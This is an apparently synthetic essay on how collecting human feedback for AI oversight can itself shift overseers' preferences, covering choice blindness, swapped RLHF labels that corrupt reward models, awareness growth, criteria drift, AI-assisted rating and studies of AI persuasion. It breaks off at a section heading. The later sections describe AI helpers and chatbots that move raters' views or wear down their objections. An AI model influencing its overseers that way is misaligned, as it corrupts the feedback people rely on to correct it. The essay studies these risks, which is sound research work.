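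Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception as the explanation. In their eye-tracking work, people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one, which suggests that those who missed it felt no conflict to resolve. More recent pupil measurements suggest that some people register a swap without reporting it, so the question is open.

Unnoticed swaps also affect memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers gave people false feedback about their own answers to a questionnaire. When people accepted the false version, they later misreported their original answer in that direction 68% of the time. By comparison, they changed 19% of the answers that the researchers had left alone. People who infer what they think from their past answers can therefore be relying on answers they never gave.

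### Swapped answers in AI feedback

Wu (2026) applied the method to AI feedback in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. After four of the choices, Wu showed participants the response they had *rejected*, told them they had selected it, and asked why. They objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in response, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

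The 91% overstates how completely people were fooled. A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the response shown was not the one she had picked. In 69 trials (34.5%), the written reasons fitted the original choice better than the response on the screen, so the participant had apparently retained part of her first judgment. In another 71 trials, the reasons were too vague to match either response. Only 42 (21%) clearly drew on the swapped-in response. Language models did most of this sorting, with some manual checking.

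Wu argues that choice blindness changes preferences as well as hiding them, but this claim rests on earlier research, including the follow-up with faces. Wu did not measure the raters' later preferences, such as by asking them to compare the same responses again. Ordinary data collection also doesn't involve swaps. The page changed after the participants had voted, so a real company would have recorded the right vote. The experiment does show that people can hold a preference between two AI outputs only weakly a second after expressing it.

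In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset after swapping some of the labels, so that the rejected response counted as the preferred one. Swapping 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. The usual quality check, how often the reward model agrees with human choices, changed little. For the small model, agreement fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

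Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, A's score is 1 point higher than B's. If a researcher swaps 20% of the votes at random, A's share falls to about 64% and the difference to 0.57. A still scores higher, so a model fitted to these votes still predicts the majority's choice.

Wu chose these swap rates, and nobody has observed them among raters. The 91% counts unnoticed swaps, not wrong votes, so it isn't an error rate either. Random swaps also model a preference shift poorly, because they weaken every preference equally, whereas a shift shared by many raters would push the scores in one direction and could reverse which output wins. Wu came closer to modeling such a shift by swapping only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which did far more damage than swapping the 30% with the largest. Wu targeted close pairs on the grounds that they are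 the most prone to choice blindness, but the evidence for that came from tests on language models, not from the 50 people.

### When a question changes what people do

Researchers have also found that asking people about an act changes how often they do it, which is called the *question–behaviour effect*. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman reported an experiment in which some residents of an American town predicted whether they would spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity if asked. Nearly half said yes. When the charity's request came a few days later, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, against 4% of those who had not.

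Later estimates are much smaller. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 116 published tests, Chantelle Wood and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.24 for questions about what people intend or expect to do, with larger effects for easy and socially desirable acts. Sarah Wilding and colleagues' meta-analysis from the same year found 0.14, with smaller effects in the better-controlled studies. In 2015, Angela Rodrigues and colleagues looked only at randomised trials on health behaviour and found 0.09 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13). They also found signs of publication bias, so the true figure may be even lower. A larger replication in 2003 did not reproduce one of the best-known early results, that students who predict whether they will vote are more likely to vote.

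A careful reader should probably assume an average effect of at most around 0.1. The effect can also occur without any change of preference, since a question about flossing might just remind someone to do what she already wanted to. For an AI company, the effect matters most when the overseer is also a user. Asking parents whether they would let an assistant read the family's messages might make a few more of them switch the feature on, and the company could then mistake the increase for independent evidence that parents want it.

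### From faces and posters to AI outputs

Comparing AI outputs resembles the free-choice experiments because a rater often has to choose between two options she likes about equally. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. According to *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, the spread is particularly large when choices are difficult. Chen and Risen's artefact, which also grows as the options become more equally liked, explains some of this pattern, but both classic explanations predict the pattern too.

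For routine comparisons, choosing an output probably changes a rater's later preferences by less than d = 0.40. Brehm's students were choosing things they might own, while a rater never has to use the output she picks, so she should have less to justify. If she is following a company's guidelines, she also has an obvious outside reason for her vote and less cause to treat it as evidence of her own taste.

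People also seem to resist changes to their preferences more when they already have a view. Wu notes that participants in the survey experiment behind *Lifting the Veil of Morality* detected between a third and a half of the reversed answers on moral issues, compared with 13% of the swapped faces and 9% of the swapped AI responses. Answering one question is less likely to change the preferences of a rater with firm opinions about privacy than those of a rater who has never thought about household assistants.

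The biggest gap in the evidence is whether choosing an item changes people's broader views as well as how much they like that item. Psychologists nearly always measure whether people like the same poster or face more after choosing it. A rater seldom sees the same output twice, so growing fond of one reply does little harm. It would matter much more if voting for one assistant that reads messages made her favour message-reading in general, because she would carry that view into every later comparison on the subject. Self-perception theory makes this plausible, since people can draw general conclusions from a single act. None of the experiments on faces, snacks or chatbot responses tested whether this happens.

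If the effect does carry over, it will push different raters in different directions. Suppose 100 raters all start with their support for message-reading at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each moves 4 points towards whatever she votes for. With balanced wording, 50 vote each way and the average stays at 50, even though every rater has shifted. If the query mentions missed swimming lessons and 70 vote in favour, the average rises to 51.6. Wording that might have caused only a response effect on its own has then also caused a small preference shift, because answering moved raters towards their votes.

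## Asking people about options they have never considered

Overseers of AI systems often have to judge actions that nobody has offered them before. A household AI assistant might propose to answer the school's emails in a parent's name, or to negotiate with the dentist's AI assistant over a cancelled appointment. Few parents have a view on either, because machines couldn't do these things until recently.

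A developer can't avoid the problem by asking only about familiar options. The assistant still has to do something when the dentist cancels, and a reward model scores every output, including outputs unlike any that raters have compared. The system must guess from old answers in these cases unless the developer asks about them, and asking may create the preference that the developer wanted to learn. If a parent has no baseline preference, any question that produces a meaningful answer must change that.

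### New facts, new options and new criteria

People usually learn something from being asked about an unfamiliar subject. The question can introduce a fact, an option or a criterion for judging, and each affects preferences differently.

Suppose the query about the family's messages mentions that the assistant sends every message to the company's servers. The rater had assumed that everything stayed on the phone, and she now wants the parents to enter changes by hand. She has learned a fact, but she still wants the same things from an assistant. She might have reached the same view after reading a newspaper article. Anyone with access to the system can check whether the statement is true.

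Suppose a rater has voted for an assistant that reads everything (A) over one that reads nothing (B). The query then includes another behaviour, C, in which the assistant reads only the messages that a parent forwards to it, and she likes C best. This is consistent with her vote, but seeing C can also change how she ranks A and B. Reading everything may now look like far more than the job requires, and she may put A below B.

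A query can also give the rater a new criterion, such as whether grandparents and school friends should have a say in whether a machine reads what they write to the family. She had thought about the calendar and the teenager's privacy, but never about people outside the house. She can now apply the criterion to doorbell cameras, shared photo albums and anything else in the afternoon's queue. The company can't check a criterion the way it can check a claim about servers.

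A single question can introduce a new fact, a new option and a new consideration. For example, "Should the assistant tell your friends that it sends their messages to our servers?" introduces the fact that messages go to the servers, the option of telling friends, and the thought that friends might matter to the decision.

### Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals

In his post *One-step hypothetical preferences*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to describe preferences that people could express but have not yet brought to mind. He observes that people are thinking about hardly any of their preferences at a given moment. Someone busy explaining an idea isn't thinking about her politics or her taste in music, though she could answer questions about both.

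In Armstrong's account, a person thinks about an issue with a *mental model*, which contains variables and the values they can take. The rater's model of the assistant might have two yes-or-no variables: whether it reads messages and whether the senders know. A separate function connects the states of the model to possible states of the world.

A *judgment* compares two sets of states within the model. Let $J(x, y)$ be positive if the overseer thinks $x$ is better than $y$ and negative if she thinks it is worse, with a larger magnitude for a stronger preference. If $x$ is "reads messages, senders know" and $y$ is "reads messages, senders don't know", $J(x, y)$ might be $3$, so $J(y, x) = -3$. For most pairs $J$ has no value, because she has never compared them.

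A hypothetical is a possible short intervention that would cause her to use some model and pass judgment within it. It could be a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background, and she doesn't have to answer aloud. If $H$ is the set of short interventions that could happen in some period, there is a map

$$F : H \to \{(M, J)\}$$

from each intervention to the model $M$ that it would bring to mind and the judgment $J$ that she would make. Remarks about missed swimming lessons and about the teenager might lead to opposite judgments. Armstrong expects many such contradictions and wants the AI system to take them into account when it works out what she prefers.

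Everyday questions mostly call up views that people more or less already have. In a *one-step hypothetical*, someone judges an issue for the first time, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls this a first tentative step towards coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought better. His version only gives the person a new problem, without making her any wiser.

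He adds two conditions to keep the AI system from changing people's values instead of learning them. The intervention must be short, because in a long conversation the system could lead someone in many small steps to a view it had chosen. It must also be the first in its period, which might be a week. By the tenth question of the week, the earlier nine may have changed the person, while her answer to the first is closer to her "unvarnished initial reaction". A week gives her some good moments for reflection without giving her much time to change.

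Under these conditions, the system can't get every answer by asking. Only one question can come first in any week, so one person can give at most 52 such answers a year, and the number of possible questions and wordings is practically unlimited. The system therefore has to estimate how she would have responded to nearly all of them.

### Do people stick to an arbitrary answer?

Avturchin, a commenter on the post, asked whether these questions reveal hidden preferences or force a choice that the person later sticks to in order to stay consistent. He suggested that he might answer the Neanderthal question at random and then find reasons why his answer had to be right.

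Armstrong replied that he expected a bit of both. He thought answers to new questions would contradict each other more often than answers to familiar ones, depending on phrasing and timing. But they wouldn't be completely random, and the pattern of contradictions would be informative. He considered the later rationalising irrelevant because nobody was planning to carry out all these interventions.

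That is correct for questions that stay hypothetical, since a person can't rationalise an answer she never gave. But the system needs data for its estimates, so some people have to answer real questions. They can end up as Avturchin described, and the rule about coming first gives them limited protection. A rater who makes up her mind about messages in week one brings that view to her first answer in week two.

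The reply is stronger if the company asks each person only one question on a subject. Suppose it writes ten versions of the question about messages and puts each version to a different group of 100 people. Support might range from 35% when the question mentions the teenager to 70% when it mentions missed lessons. No one has an earlier answer to defend, and the company learns how first reactions depend on the wording. It still has to decide how much weight to give each wording, and it can only estimate what a particular parent thinks from other people's answers.

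Ordinary data collection differs from this because raters judge dozens of related items in one sitting. There is a little direct evidence for Avturchin's worry in that setting. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine people who build products with language models as they graded a model's outputs. One participant mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade only to be consistent with their earlier grades. This participant knew that the grade differed from their opinion, so it was a response effect and not the lasting rationalisation Avturchin had in mind. A system that learned from those grades would still have learned an opinion the participant did not hold.

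### Beliefs when new possibilities appear

Decision theorists use the term *awareness growth* for starting to consider a possibility that had never occurred to you. This differs from learning that something unlikely is true. A parent who sees a 1% chance that the assistant will leak messages has already considered leaks, while one who has never thought of leaks hasn't given them any probability.

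Standard Bayesian learning covers only the first parent. When she learns something, she rules out the possibilities that conflict with it and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for the opposite case, in which possibilities appear. The old ones give up probability in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. If $P$ is her probability before and $P^+$ her probability afterwards, then for any two incompatible old possibilities A and B,

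$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}$$

Suppose a parent thinks that if the assistant reads messages, there is a 60% chance that the calendar becomes reliable and a 40% chance that it stays muddled. She then learns from a query that the teenager might move her chats to another app. The parent treats this as a separate outcome and gives it 20%. She splits the remaining 80% between the original outcomes in the old ratio of three to two, so they get 48% and 32%. If she later learns that the teenager won't move, she returns to 60% and 40% by ordinary Bayesian learning. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new outcome should get.

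Karni and Vierø construct possible states of the world from acts and consequences. Each state assigns one consequence to every act, so two acts and two consequences make four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. People can also discover a new act, or a new link between an act and a consequence they already knew. For example, French doctors in Panama knew about yellow fever and stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, but they didn't realise that the water bred the mosquitoes that carried the disease.

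Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rational people can violate reverse Bayesianism. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair rather than just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning his birthday party, an innocent explanation that had never occurred to him. If he had thought an affair nine times as likely as a friendship, he might now think them equally likely. Under reverse Bayesianism, the ratio should stay at nine to one.

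Their second kind of counterexample divides the old possibilities more finely instead of adding a rival one. Someone expects the local cinema to show either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She then realises that the language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the owner has simple tastes and associates easy language with thrillers, so she now thinks a thriller is more likely, relative to a comedy, than she did before.

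A defender of the rule could split these stories into two steps, with a gain in awareness that leaves the ratios alone followed by ordinary learning that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing justifies the learning in the second step, since the man receives no further evidence after he hears about the party. In their view, awareness growth can change how all of a person's old possibilities relate to each other, so there is no general way to separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. They accept the rule when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. Queries to overseers will often fail that condition, since a company tends to mention a possibility because it bears on the choice.

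### What a rule for preferences would need

Reverse Bayesianism is about beliefs. The closest equivalent for preferences would keep a person's ranking of the old options fixed when a query adds something new. Developers already rely on such a rule when they use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output its own score, so the odds that a rater picks A over B can't depend on whether she has also seen C. A rater who moves A below B after learning that parents could forward messages breaks this rule, but she isn't obviously irrational.

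Karni and Vierø's theory does assume that a person's ranking of gambles over familiar outcomes stays the same however many acts she knows about. In later work, they quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who in 1966 called a theory "remarkably empty" because complete knowledge of someone's preferences among existing goods would reveal nothing about her preferences once a new good appeared. Karni and Vierø's theory avoids this problem by preserving attitudes to risk and the relative likelihood of old events.

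This works reasonably well for new options and facts, which correspond roughly to new acts and new links. A new criterion is harder to fit in, because it can change how much the familiar outcomes matter or split one of them into several. Once the rater thinks about the people who write to the family, "the assistant reads messages" covers two options, one in which the senders know and one in which they don't. She may rank the first above entering changes by hand and the second below it. Her earlier vote for A didn't distinguish between them, so a rule that preserved her old preference would have to specify which one it applies to.

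Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, offer a rule that looks forward instead. A person's present preferences should match what she expects to prefer after her awareness has grown, provided that nothing else about her changes for the worse. In the simplest case, where she expects only her values to change, she can take an average. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 70% chance that her more aware self would rate message-reading at 40 out of 100, and a 30% chance that she would rate it at 80. Her present rating should then be

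$$0.7 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 80 = 52$$

The proviso is hard to apply in elicitation because a query makes the rater commit to an answer as well as consider something new, and choosing can change preferences on its own. To apply the rule, the company would need to know what she would prefer if she had learned of the senders without voting. It could estimate this better by having some people read about the senders without voting and comparing their preferences with those of people who read and voted.

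### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

Even perfect questioning might not help with some options. L. A. Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour but can't know what it is like to see red until she sees it. Paul argues that people deciding whether to have a first child are in the same position. Decision theory requires them to assign a value to each outcome, which they can't do if the value depends on what parenthood will be like for them. Choosing on that basis is therefore not rational. Parenthood may also replace the core preferences they had when they chose.

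Having an assistant that reads messages is probably not a transformative experience, since most parents know what it is like when someone reads over their shoulder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes critics who make a similar reply about parenthood. Elizabeth Harman, for instance, argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul answers that if the evidence is good enough, parenthood is no longer transformative for that person. Paul's argument therefore applies to some overseers more than others, and it is more plausible for an AI companion that someone would confide in every day for years than for a calendar.

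Other people's reports might make up for someone's lack of experience with an option. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they see. It seems rational to look. Paul objects that someone who relies on such reports isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience would be like for her. For a developer who only wants to predict whether people will be satisfied, that objection matters less than the possibility that experience changes preferences. If 95% of families want to keep a companion after a year, it may have met a need they already had, or a year of use may have changed what they wanted.

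Steele and Stefánsson accept that people can't specify such outcomes in advance but deny that this makes rational choice impossible. People can judge how good or bad the surprises tend to be from similar past decisions, such as career changes. An overseer's answer about an AI companion could then count as a rough forecast that the developer should expect to revise.

### When a language model asks the questions

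A language model can raise new considerations much faster than a fixed questionnaire. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they liked, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. It gave them examples to judge, yes-or-no questions or open-ended questions. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing examples. All 388 participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers from their earlier responses.

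On a measure that gave higher scores for learning quickly, the interviews beat written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Users also reported that the interviews brought up considerations they had not anticipated. In one transcript, for example, GPT-4's question was whether it is ethical to steal bread if you can afford it but the shop is closed. The user said no, because breaking in would damage the shop. The user answered this unusual case with a criterion they had perhaps never applied to stealing bread before.

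Li, Tamkin and colleagues checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test question, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share among people who had written a paragraph, and saw no effect. But the people who wrote paragraphs had also just spent time working out what they wanted, so the comparison can't reveal changes that both activities cause.

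The groups were also small, with 20 to 30 people for each method in each domain. If 75 interviewed people and 25 writers answer a question that divides opinion evenly, chance alone will often produce a gap of 10 percentage points. Shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the averages. The result is therefore mainly evidence against a large shift in a common direction right after five minutes of questions.

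Writing a description first didn't necessarily capture a settled preference either. One user wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The user may have forgotten about universities until an example came up.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners doing a routine task, building automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants could edit, and had them mark outputs as good or bad. It then selected the checks that best matched their marks.

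Participants needed criteria to grade, but they worked them out by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing outputs that only partly met this standard, they wanted to require that *most* of the items be proper nouns. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that broke a rule against hashtags.

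*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024; final version 2026) later found drift in two more demanding subjects, nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts and lay users wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised them after seeing a language model's output. Five language models did the same. Experts often produced their criteria on reading the prompt and added others in response to errors in the output, while lay users responded more to gaps in it.

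The three sources' criteria also became more alike after seeing outputs, because all of them wrote about features of those outputs. The outputs may have drawn attention to things that mattered. But the sources may also have considered only what the outputs brought to mind, in which case they would all miss a serious omission that no output suggested. Szymanski and colleagues warn that if language models alone set the criteria, the criteria may fit flawed responses too closely.

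### Discovery or contamination?

When a person revises a criterion, she may have discovered something she cares about or merely absorbed a suggestion. Either can be a preference shift, so measuring the size of the shift doesn't show which happened, and the circumstances of the revision are better evidence.

The hashtag case looks like discovery, because tweets contain hashtags whichever model processes them, and the participant had not foreseen a real ambiguity in the task. The change from "all" to "most" is harder to judge. The participants may have realised that the strict rule rejected useful outputs, or they may have become used to the model's mistakes. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, because participants adapted them to the outputs they were judging. They compare this to courts, which never completely settle their standards as new cases arrive,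 although courts don't usually take their cases from a single source whose errors are all similar.

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the model. Half the graders would see outputs in which 90% of the extracted items are proper nouns, and the other half would see outputs in which 50% are. Both groups would write down their rules before seeing any of the same outputs. If both settled on "most", the rule would probably reflect what they want from the task. If only the group with the worse outputs relaxed the rule, they would have lowered their standard to suit the model, and a developer who used that standard to judge the next model would be too lenient.

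New criteria need a different test, because mentioning a consideration can make people give it more weight. For example, one group of raters could read a question about whether the people who write to the family should have a say, a second could read an equally long question about how much battery the assistant uses, and a third could read neither. All three groups would then compare the same assistants, which differ in battery use and in whether they tell senders. If the first group gives senders' consent more weight than the third group does, but the second group gives battery use hardly any more, the question about senders has probably reminded people of something they care about. If battery use gains just as much weight, the raters are probably judging by whatever they have just read.

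## When an AI helps the overseer to judge

Overseers often have to judge outputs that they don't fully understand. For example, a rater may have to choose between two pieces of code when she can't tell from reading them whether either will run. UK AISI uses a similar example to explain *scalable oversight*, the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people can no longer judge it efficiently. One common response is to have another AI help the overseer.

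Raters can need help even with everyday outputs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and an AI fact-checker judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. Both could search the web. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%, so a developer has good reason to show raters what the fact-checker found. But whatever the helper shows a rater becomes part of the query and can affect both her answer and what she prefers afterwards.

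### Suggested labels, critiques and debates

The simplest kind of help is a suggested label, where an AI judges the item first and the overseer can change its verdict. An AI can also write a critique, which describes an output's faults. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and the overseer decides between them.

All three can change what she believes about the facts, how much weight she gives a criterion, or the preference itself. Suppose the rater comparing household assistants sees a suggested vote for the one that reads the family's messages. She may assume the AI that made the suggestion has checked that assistant's security, which is a belief about a fact. If the suggestion comes with the tag "more reliable calendar", she may give reliability more weight. Or she may accept the suggestion without much thought and later come to like what she voted for.

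A critique might give the overseer a fact that someone can check, such as where the messages go, or a new criterion, which nobody can check in the same way. After an afternoon of critiques about privacy, she may object to message-reading that she would once have found harmless.

Debate is attractive because one side can challenge the other's false claims, but the debaters also determine which considerations the overseer hears. If one argues from missed appointments and the other from the teenager's privacy, neither may mention the people who write to the family. She also has to pick a winner, and she may carry that side's view into later comparisons.

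### Labels that arrive with a suggestion

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested suggested labels on a task with several plausible answers. They took 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and asked people to tag each with any of 20 themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's tags as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

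The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested tags when people couldn't see the suggestions, and between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, when they could. One theme, that people based vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 quotes to 19 when people saw plain-text suggestions. The aided groups felt more confident but did not work faster, though they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed simple test questions about as often as the unaided group, so they hadn't stopped reading.

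The suggestions also distorted the evaluation of GPT-4. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against tags from people who worked without help and 0.79 against tags from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. A developer who evaluates a model against ratings that the model helped to produce is partly comparing the model with itself.

GPT-4 may have been right about some of the tags that unaided people left out. Schroeder and colleagues' data can't show whether it was, because the only standard was what most unaided people chose, and people often disagreed about the themes.

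Suggestions don't always have such a large effect. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful images and text, had its annotators label 500 new items without the model's hints. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. If the hints had pulled everyone towards the same answers, agreement should have been noticeably higher with them. But these hints covered the text and the image separately, which may have left more of the final judgment to the annotators. Agreement between annotators also doesn't measure how closely they followed the model.

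Some raters are easier to influence than others. On a task with right answers, annotators in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) who viewed AI favourably left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference.

### Influence that carries over to the next judgment

People in those experiments could see the suggestion while they gave their labels, so the changes may have been response effects. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, looked at answers that people gave before seeing the AI's.

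Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. Each person in a new group then judged 300 sets. For every set, they answered, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own.

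Participants' initial answers drifted towards the classifier's bias, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. Their answers did not drift this way when they saw other people's answers. The classifier was more biased than those people, and participants also deferred to it more, changing their answer in 33% of disagreements with the classifier, compared with 11% of disagreements with a person.

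The classifier exaggerated the original bias because people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt, but when they used random labels with the same tilt, it called every set sad. If the labels contain no other pattern, a classifier makes the fewest errors by always giving the more common answer.

Feedback on unfamiliar questions may resemble the random labels. Suppose raters have no settled view on message-reading, and the wording of a query leads 53% of them to favour it. A helper trained on their votes might then suggest message-reading almost every time, and later raters would learn from its suggestions.

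An accurate helper can improve people's unaided judgment in the same way. When people estimated the percentage of dots on a screen that were moving right, working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one had, although both had influenced them equally.

Questions about faces and dots have right answers, and people may be less willing to rely on a machine to judge what they want. But Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect on a social judgment. White men appeared in 85% of an image generator's pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, people more often picked a White man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager.

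### Models that take a side

Experiments on attitudes come closer to measuring preferences. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an early one, in which 1,506 people were asked to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Most people with an assistant considered its suggestions balanced, even when they contradicted the person's own view.

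A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

Larger experiments have used models explicitly instructed to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a model for about nine minutes on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved people's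 agreement 4.6 points further than the debaters did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on what people did as well as on what they thought.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation. The stealth approach had little effect largely because the subject rarely came up, and 40% of the first group never had a conversation that mentioned it.

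Three of these projects measured attitudes again later:

| Experiment | Delay | What remained of the immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, a side experiment on social media | 3 weeks | 0.101 of 0.168 standard deviations (60%) |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5–10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points (about 14%) |

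The last figure comes from a comparison with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, so it comes close to directly measuring a preference shift. The shift is small but not zero, and it followed a single conversation, whereas a rater may work with a helper for weeks.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the political danger of chatbots, since users rarely discuss any given policy with them. This is less reassuring for oversight, because a rater's AI helper always addresses the question she is judging, and she is paid to read what it writes. But developers don't normally tell a rating helper to persuade anyone, so its average effect is probably smaller than that of the openly persuasive conversation.

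### Google DeepMind's case for assistance

In a post on human–AI complementarity, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that developers should help raters because people and AI systems have different strengths. They propose two methods. In *rater assistance*, an AI points out flaws or does part of the rating task. In *hybridization*, people and AI judge separately, and the developer uses whichever judgment is likely to be better for each item.

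The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues combined the two. The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. A majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3% of those sentences. Sending them to raters and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When raters could also see the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that last gain, because the researchers let earlier participants take part again.

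Other kinds of help did worse. Raters who saw the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were very accurate when it was right, but less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters only the search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not significantly change accuracy on those it had got wrong.

The benefit faded as raters improved. In a later round, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, and the quotations no longer helped significantly with the difficult sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate.

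Jain and colleagues also expect people to remain necessary because human values change, and because an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. They argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human preference.

A commenter on the post objected that people answer differently in different contexts, and sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them. The researchers replied that they meant only that a value has to be one people hold, even if a particular rater in a hurry misreports it. That seems right, but it makes the design of the AI's help more important. For instance, they imagine an AI that drafts a constitution from people's answers and pushes back when later criticisms contradict those answers. This might help someone notice a mistake, but it might also talk her out of the better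 of her two opinions.

### No answer key

In the fact-checking experiments, the researchers could tell good help from bad because every sentence had an answer label. They could look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong and see whether raters had followed it. Nobody can do that for the question about the family's messages. Suppose 50% of raters favour message-reading without help and 70% favour it with help. The votes would look the same whether the helper had told raters something they were glad to learn or worn down a reasonable objection. Jain and colleagues give moral reasoning as an example of a domain where there may be no good way to get answer labels.

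People's movement towards the helper's view is weak evidence that the view is better. The chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues argued against whatever each person already thought. In the open conversation, it moved opponents of basic income towards the policy by 0.22 standard deviations and supporters away from it by 0.42. Both groups may have learned something from hearing the other side. But a company that wanted to raise or lower support for the policy could have told the chatbot to argue only for it or only against it.

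Asking people whether they found the help useful wouldn't solve the problem either. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### Reducing the influence, and the price of doing so

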